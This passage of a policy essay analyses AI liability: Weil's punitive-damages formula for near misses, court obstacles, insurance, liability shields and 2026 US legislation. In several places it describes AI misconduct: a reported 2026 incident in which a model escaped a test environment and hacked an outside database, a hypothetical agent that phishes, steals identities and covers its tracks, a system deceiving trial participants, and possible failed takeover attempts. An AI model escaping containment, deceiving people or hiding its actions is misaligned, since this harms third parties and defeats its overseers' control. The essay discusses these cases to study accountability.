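- N is the expected uninsurable harm, which is $2 billion in the example. The jury should estimate it from what the company knew, or should have known, when it trained or deployed the system.
- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is the total expected compensable harm. Dividing one by the other gives the plaintiff's share.
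- EP is an elasticity. It measures how far preventing this plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. EA is the average elasticity for all the compensable harms.

If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, the elasticity is 1. If they reduce the uninsurable risk by only 10 percent, it is 0.2. Suppose, to extend Weil's example, that the system also made billing errors that cost other people $10 million. Teaching it not to deceive people might have an elasticity of 1, and teaching it to add correctly might have an elasticity of 0.2. With an average elasticity of 0.6, the trial participants would share about $1.67 billion and the victims of the billing errors about $330 million. The total is still $2 billion, but most of it goes to the people whose injuries are more closely related to the uninsurable risk.

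### What if the near miss was unlikely?

The example doesn't include the probability of the near miss, which affects how much the company would expect to pay. Weil doesn't do this calculation, but if there was only a 10 percent chance at deployment that the system would injure trial participants, the company would expect to pay 10 percent of $2 billion, or $200 million, for creating $2 billion of expected harm.

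Whether the formula corrects this depends on what CT means. Weil defines it as *expected* harm, which in this case was 10 percent of $10 million, or $1 million. Each participant's $100,000 is a tenth of that, so each would receive $200 million and the total award would be $20 billion. A 10 percent chance of paying $20 billion has an expected cost of $2 billion, which is the right amount. But later in the post, Weil says estimating CT means finding out how much compensable harm the system "has actually done". That would be $10 million, which again gives an award of $2 billion and an expected cost of $200 million. The figures in his Lawfare example also use the actual harm.

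The choice also affects a danger that Weil raises: companies may prevent the small failures without making a catastrophe less likely. Suppose the company trains its system to be honest only with trial participants. This halves the chance of the near miss to 5 percent and leaves the larger risk unchanged. If CT is the expected harm, the award doubles to $40 billion and the expected cost stays at $2 billion, so the company saves nothing on punitive damages. If CT is the actual harm, the expected cost falls from $200 million to $100 million, so the company profits from hiding the problem.

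Expected harm is therefore the better definition, but it soon produces awards too large to collect. An award of $20 billion is twice the largest insurance policy that Weil thought available. A company that eliminated near misses would pay no punitive damages, however large the remaining risk.

Weil acknowledges this limit in his Noema essay. If there are 1,000 near misses for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount. If there are only 10 near misses, punitive damages probably can't deter the worst risks. In the clinical trial with a 10 percent chance of a near miss, there would be 50 near misses for every catastrophe. With insurance capped at $10 billion, punitive damages could cover a catastrophe of up to $500 billion, half the size of the one in the example.

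Weil told AXRP that the near misses don't have to happen, as long as companies expect them. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, worried that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil thought there might be failed takeover attempts first, or systems too short-sighted to wait for a better opportunity. But he said he didn't know how common such cases would be, and that other policies would be needed if they were rare.

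### Getting such an award past a court

The victims of an AI accident could seldom prove the malice or recklessness that punitive damages require, so Weil would drop the requirement. He argues that the economic reason for punitive damages is that compensatory damages sometimes deter too little, which can happen even without malice. The law and economics scholars Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made a similar argument decades ago, but courts did not follow them, and Weil told AXRP that he was unlikely to have more success. State legislatures could change the rule, but he conceded that they almost never pass laws that make it easier to sue.

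Constitutional limits on punitive damages are a further obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down punitive damages of 145 times the compensatory award and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process. The ratio in Weil's example is 200 to 1, and it rises to 2,000 to 1 if the near miss had a 10 percent chance. Weil notes that some precedents allow high multiples. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld a ratio of 526 to 1, and the lead opinion considered how much harm the defendant's scheme could have done. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court said that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts, and that juries may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit. Nearly all of the $1 trillion in harm in Weil's example would fall on such people. He hopes a statute would help by giving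 companies fair notice, but notice would not overcome this objection.

Weil also explained that in almost every state, nobody can sue for the value of a life to the person who lost it. Relatives can sue only for their own losses, so if the rule were taken literally, there would be no damages for a quick and painless extinction, because no relatives would be left. He doubted that courts would apply the rule that literally, but he wanted legislatures to fix it. If damages instead counted each life at $10 million, the deaths of 8 billion people would come to $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would justify $80 billion in punitive damages.

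The jury would also have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil suggests that organizations such as METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models for dangerous behavior, could list the ways a system might cause one, then estimate whether the system was capable of each and how likely it was to try. He points out that regulators have to make similar estimates with less information, because they act before anything has gone wrong. He says juries' estimates need not be accurate, as long as they don't err consistently in one direction.

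This would be difficult because experts disagree so widely about these risks. If an expert put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02 percent instead of 0.2 percent, the award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million, and the jury would have no record of past catastrophes to check either figure against. The economist Robin Hanson had proposed a simpler rule, a set formula that raises damages with the number of danger signs met on a checklist. Weil found that formula arbitrary and thought juries would still need considerable discretion, for instance to decide whether a system that partly improves itself counts as self-improving.

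Ramakrishnan also warns that the prospect of lawsuits gives developers a reason to test less, because safety tests can help plaintiffs show that a developer knew of a danger. Weil's standard of what the company *should* have known reduces this problem, but a jury still needs some way to find out what the tests would have shown.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked into an online database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Ramakrishnan calls this the first known case of a misaligned model escaping from a frontier AI company and causing trouble outside it. The incident closely resembles a near miss Weil had described to AXRP two years earlier, in which a system takes over the server it runs on and harms some people before anyone shuts it down. The elasticity is probably high, since better containment would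 also help against a more dangerous model. It is harder to say how much worse the incident could have been. If OpenAI could show that it had good reason beforehand to believe the model's goals were narrow, Weil's formula would produce a much smaller award.

Ramakrishnan also cites a February 2026 Bloomberg report that a hacker had used Anthropic's Claude to steal sensitive Mexican data. Weil's framework covers misuse as well as misalignment, so the theft could count as a near miss if the safeguards that failed were also meant to stop, say, an attack on a power grid.

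It is unclear whether anyone has sued over either incident. A plaintiff's claim could fail before a jury considered punitive damages, because a company that spends money investigating a break-in, with no equipment damaged, may have suffered only pure economic loss, which plaintiffs can seldom recover in negligence. Products liability would not help Hugging Face either, because the model escaped from an internal test. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts should require developers to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. Without some such change, a developer could have a serious near miss and owe no damages.

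## Should tort law lead AI governance or fill gaps left by regulation?

Gaps like this one help explain why van der Merwe and colleagues gave tort law only a supporting role. They wrote in May 2024 that if they had to choose between tort law and regulation by an agency, they would probably choose regulation. Lawsuits could serve as a stopgap until regulation arrived and could back it up afterwards, as they do in aviation, driving and food production. Weil replied that August that liability should lead and regulation should deal with what liability misses.

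### What each side expected of regulators

Regulation applies before anyone is hurt. An agency sets safety standards, checks whether companies follow them and fines those that don't. It might also require a license to train or release an especially dangerous model. In the worm case, an inspector could have told the company to isolate its test machines. The print shop can sue only after the damage is done, and only if it can trace the worm. Some victims can't trace the cause, for example because a thief used AI to steal their bank password and they never learned that AI played a part. Judges also sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" liability unfair, even when the company could pay.

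Van der Merwe and colleagues nevertheless wanted to keep lawsuits after regulation arrived. An agency may fall behind the technology, while a jury can consider what was reasonable on the facts of one case. Lobbyists can influence one agency more easily than the courts of 50 states. Possible damages on top of a fine also give companies more reason to obey the rules, especially where inspectors would struggle to spot a violation. Since following the rules doesn't normally guarantee a win in court, companies also have a reason to do more than the rules require.

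Weil favored liability largely because AI companies understand their models far better than regulators do. Regulators have to choose precautions in advance with less knowledge, so some rules will be too strict and others too lax. Companies would probably adopt the obviously worthwhile precautions even without rules if they expected to pay for the harm. Regulators are also poorly placed to make companies look for new precautions. In Weil's view, no set of rules could now make very capable systems safe, short of a global ban on models above some level of capability.

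His argument depends on companies expecting to pay. For catastrophes, that requires the punitive damages he proposes, which courts don't now award. Without them, a company may have too little reason to take even obvious precautions, which a rule could at least require.

### Slow courts, lay juries and overconfident companies

Van der Merwe and colleagues worried that tort law would develop too slowly. Judges can make new rules only when cases reach them, a case can take years or even decades, and most viable claims settle before judgment, as the Garcia case later did.

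Weil agreed that courts might be too slow and wanted legislatures to set the liability rules early. He argued that the rules can work before anyone wins a case, as long as companies expect to pay. But relying on legislatures gives up tort law's main practical advantage, that it already applies without new legislation. His proposal needs a statute about as much as regulation does, and by his own account such statutes are rare.

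Another worry was that judges and juries lack the expertise to decide whether a developer took reasonable care. They can hear from experts, but many leading researchers have close ties to the companies. Weil replied that strict liability would spare courts this question, and that regulators have less evidence than juries. He is right, but juries have more evidence only because someone has already been hurt. An agency can also keep specialists on its staff and revise its estimates, whereas each jury has to learn the subject from scratch.

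Weil conceded that tort law can't deal with election interference or political disinformation, because they rarely cause an injury that a person can sue over. Van der Merwe and colleagues would use regulation to require developers to take precautions against these harms.

They also feared a "winner's curse", in which the company that most underestimates the danger is the one that releases its model. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models. Each would earn $20 million from a release, and the true expected harm is $50 million. The companies estimate the harm at $10 million, $30 million, $50 million, $70 million and $90 million. Their average estimate is correct, but the company with the lowest estimate still releases its model. The threat of lawsuits doesn't stop it because it expects few. A rule that binds every company, regardless of its own estimate of the risk, would stop it.

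### Would compulsory insurance solve this?

Weil would instead require liability insurance, with more cover required as models gained potentially dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy a model unless it found a policy it could afford or raised enough capital to insure itself. In the example, an insurer that estimated the harm correctly would charge at least $50 million, so the overconfident company would lose at least $30 million by releasing its model. The company would also pay the premium straight away, while a verdict might be years off. For this reason, Van der Merwe and colleagues thought premiums might influence companies more reliably than the prospect of lawsuits.

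The overconfident company could still look for an insurer that is overconfident too. Insurers have their own money at stake, but they have no past AI catastrophes to base a price on. Van der Merwe and colleagues pointed out that insurers usually want a cap on what they might have to pay, and might find risks of such uncertain size impossible to insure. Some researchers also doubt that insurers do much to make their customers safer. In May 2024, the public record didn't make clear whether frontier developers had liability insurance at all. If no insurer would sell a policy, only companies rich enough to insure themselves could deploy their models under Weil's requirement.

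Weil admitted that his scheme was "a bit of a hybrid" of liability and regulation. Someone in government would have to decide, before any harm occurred, how much insurance each capability requires. An insurer's refusal to cover a model would also have the same effect on its developer as an agency's refusal to license it. But the insurer has better incentives, since it loses money if it covers a model that turns out to be dangerous and loses a customer if it rejects a safe one.

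### The bargain for nuclear power

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as Weil described it, limited the liability of civilian nuclear power producers in the United States and required them to buy insurance up to that limit. The public bears the risk of any harm beyond it.

Van der Merwe and colleagues had cited the Act as an example of how a statute can change or replace ordinary tort law. They also listed nuclear power among the industries where regulation and liability work together. Weil took them to be suggesting the Act as a possible model for AI, which goes further than what they wrote, and he objected to its limit on liability. Suppose the limit is $10 billion and an AI model could cause a $200 billion accident. A precaution that reduced the damage to $20 billion would save society $180 billion, but the developer would still owe $10 billion.

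Weil thought nuclear regulators know how to make power plants safe, although he blamed their rules for almost entirely stifling the industry since the 1970s. Because he thought no regulator knows how to make AI safe, he wanted developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst accidents. In his view, the nuclear bargain makes sense for AI only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims.

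A cap matters more for a company as rich as Google than for one that couldn't pay anyway. It would also undermine Weil's punitive damages if it covered them.

### Liability shields

Many companies would prefer a guarantee that they won't lose in court if they follow the rules. By default, following them is only evidence of reasonable care, and a jury can still find the company negligent. A conditional liability shield makes compliance a complete or partial defense.

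Suppose a regulation requires companies to test dangerous models on machines with no outside connection. A company obeys, but one of its engineers warns that a worm could still leave on a memory stick, and that blocking the ports would cost almost nothing. The company could lose a lawsuit for ignoring the warning, unless complying with the regulation completely shields it from tort liability.

Van der Merwe and colleagues feared that shields of this kind would "ossify" safety practices while AI safety is still poorly understood. They rejected a broad, unconditional shield like Section 230 but did not rule out conditional ones, which might balance innovation and safety. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, shows how a conditional shield might work. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), it would have protected developers that complied with standards written by third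 parties, even if those standards were not part of the law.

### What Weil would leave to other policies

Besides a possible shortage of near misses, Weil listed several problems that liability can't solve alone:

- Developers may operate in countries where US judgments have no force. A treaty under which countries, especially the United States and China, enforced each other's tort judgments would help, but it may not be feasible.
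- If a government nationalized AI development, private lawsuits would lose much of their effect. Weil noted that most regulation would too.
- A foreign state may steal a model. The developer might be liable for the consequences and still be unable to keep out state hackers, so Weil thought that security rules and direct government help might be necessary.
- An open release may speed up rivals. Weil imagined Chinese labs learning from a Llama model that Meta had released for anyone to download. OpenAI then hurries to stay ahead and releases a system that hurts people. It would be implausible to hold Meta liable, so some direct regulation of open releases may be justified.

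Weil would also use prizes and public funding to support safety research, and perhaps antitrust exemptions and international agreements to slow a race between developers. These exceptions are broad enough that liability can't be the main response if the greatest danger is a stolen model or a race with China. His argument is stronger if the greatest danger is an American company's own model misbehaving.

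### Contracts instead of lawsuits

After California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the policy writer Dean Ball considered how to protect AI developers from tort suits. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he warned that such suits, which the American software industry has mostly avoided, could end the industry's dynamism. But he thought defending the status quo was the riskiest strategy, because judges could impose strict liability on AI without any legislature voting for it.

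Ball considered two compromises that would limit developers' liability. Under the first, developers would have to accept the rules of a central regulator, either a government agency or a private body like the one that oversees securities brokers. The second would protect companies that chose to follow a set of best practices. A startup with a new safety method could ignore the practices and rely on insurance. This would leave room for new methods, but companies that followed the practices would still have little reason to go beyond them.

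He also sketched a more radical system in which AI agents would negotiate a contract for each commercial use of a model. The developer might offer generous coverage to a florist and much less to a hospital. Legislators could set minimum terms, and participating developers would receive protection from tort claims.

The print shop would have no such contract. Ball suggested that contracts could include compensation for outsiders. A commenter objected that outsiders need not agree to these terms, and that what they would accept depends on what they could win in court without a contract. This is a serious weakness in Ball's suggestion, since a shield would take away outsiders' right to sue and let other people negotiate their compensation.

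Ball said his system probably wouldn't cover catastrophes. He thought liability alone gave companies only a weak incentive to prevent them, because managers tend to ignore such extreme costs. He suggested pooled insurance like the nuclear industry's, or technical standards aimed at catastrophic risk. His argument supports van der Merwe and colleagues' doubts about relying on tort law, as well as Weil's idea of charging premiums, which managers would find harder to ignore.

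### Frazier's case for waiting

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, argued in AI Frontiers in June 2025 that it was too early to rely heavily on tort law. He said that society had not yet settled what it expects of AI, and that judges without technical training could shape the industry in ways they didn't intend. He had similar doubts about the states, where legislators were considering most of the country's more than 1,000 AI bills. Small companies might not be able to hire lawyers to track all the resulting laws, as large ones could. He wanted Congress to prevent 50 different state regimes.

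Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, replied that disagreement about AI is a reason to use liability. Legislators have to agree roughly how dangerous AI is before they can decide how strict a safety rule should be. Liability doesn't require this agreement, because companies pay according to the injuries that actually happen. This is a good answer for ordinary injuries, but for catastrophes an insurer or a jury would still have to quantify the disputed risk.

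Weil also thought Frazier exaggerated the problem of conflicting state laws. The basic elements of negligence are much the same across states, and strict liability sets no compliance rules that could differ between them. Van der Merwe and colleagues had been less confident, noting that states disagree about when gun manufacturers are liable for mass shootings and could similarly disagree about the misuse of AI. Even so, a company can sell one model nationwide and treat different liability rules as a cost, whereas conflicting rules about the model's design might force it to build several versions.

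The two also disagreed about a Rhode Island bill, S0358, which Weil had helped design. He gave the example of a user who asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks. Under current law, the victims may have to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the agent's conduct would be a tort for a human and neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended or could have foreseen it. For torts that depend on the wrongdoer's state of mind, the court would presume that the agent had the same state of mind as a human who acted that way, but the developer could try to rebut this.

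Frazier objected that developers could be liable under the bill even if they had taken considerable care. Weil accused him of mischaracterizing the bill, but Frazier was right on this point, and this liability is how the bill closes the gap that Weil describes.

### Lawsuits and pre-emption in Washington

Weil and Frazier wrote while Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on many state AI laws, which the House had passed as part of a budget bill. Weil feared that the moratorium would leave no accountability, since Congress had a poor record of passing technology laws. The moratorium never took effect.

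It is unclear how far the federal proposal would have limited lawsuits. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, wrote that it would have overridden every state AI law except generally applicable ones. On this reading, ordinary negligence law would probably have survived, but Rhode Island's bill would not. A document on the Senate Commerce Committee's website read a similar provision much more broadly, arguing that a ban on "regulating" AI would also block suits over deaths and injuries because the Supreme Court has treated common law as a form of regulation.

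In March 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress for a national AI framework. The White House's *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommended that national security agencies understand frontier models and plan for the concerns they raise. The administration also wanted to stop states from penalizing developers when third parties use their models unlawfully (quoted in Fox News' *White House unveils its first federal AI framework*). Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) described this as a shield against lawsuits. But according to CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, states would keep their generally applicable laws, and these normally include negligence law. If "penalize" includes awarding damages, the proposal could block suits like the one over the Florida State University shooting.

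The quoted passage doesn't require developers to meet any safety standard in return for this protection. This is close to the unconditional shield that van der Merwe and colleagues opposed, but it covers only misuse by third parties. It wouldn't obviously protect the developer of Weil's phishing agent, because no human user broke the law in that example.

California, New York and Illinois now require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Van der Merwe and colleagues had expected safety rules to help plaintiffs prove negligence. However, Bullock noted that xAI complies with California's law by describing its safety practices only briefly and in general terms. Such vague commitments are hard to violate and give a plaintiff little to use in proving negligence. This supports Weil's view that companies have little reason to exceed what a rule requires.

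The federal government has also shown that regulators can act quickly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its model Fable 5. Bullock explained that, in practice, the company had to withdraw the model from the public. No injured person had to sue first, which is the advantage that van der Merwe and colleagues saw in regulation. But the department used powers that Congress had not designed for frontier AI, and Bullock objected that the company received no due process.

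In July Representative Jay Obernolte introduced *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that comes close to what van der Merwe and colleagues wanted. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and hire independent auditors, and the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. States could no longer impose their own transparency, auditing or incident-reporting rules on developers for catastrophic risk. They could still enforce generally applicable laws, which should include ordinary tort law. The bill might block a state from imposing Weil's insurance requirement, because it restricts state laws that make developers obtain outside approval before releasing a model.

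The bill also contains a conditional shield, but it protects auditors. Licensed organizations that assess the largest developers would be immune from suits over catastrophes unless a plaintiff could prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Bullock had warned that auditors whom AI companies choose and pay compete to cause those companies the least trouble. He thought that under Illinois's law, only the uncertain prospect of tort liability would discourage companies from hiring auditors who approve everything. Under the federal bill, a careless auditor could lose its license but would rarely have to pay damages.

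Senators discussed a bill that would place a "duty of care" on developers, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). "Duty of care" is a term from tort law, but *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) described a power for the commerce secretary to request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. The senators had published no text, so it was unclear whether injured people could also sue. By September 29 the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

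The delay supports the argument for tort law as a stopgap, since injured people can sue while Congress negotiates. It is less encouraging for Weil, who also needs legislators to act. In October, a House Democrat did release draft legislation to make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. On the same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks.
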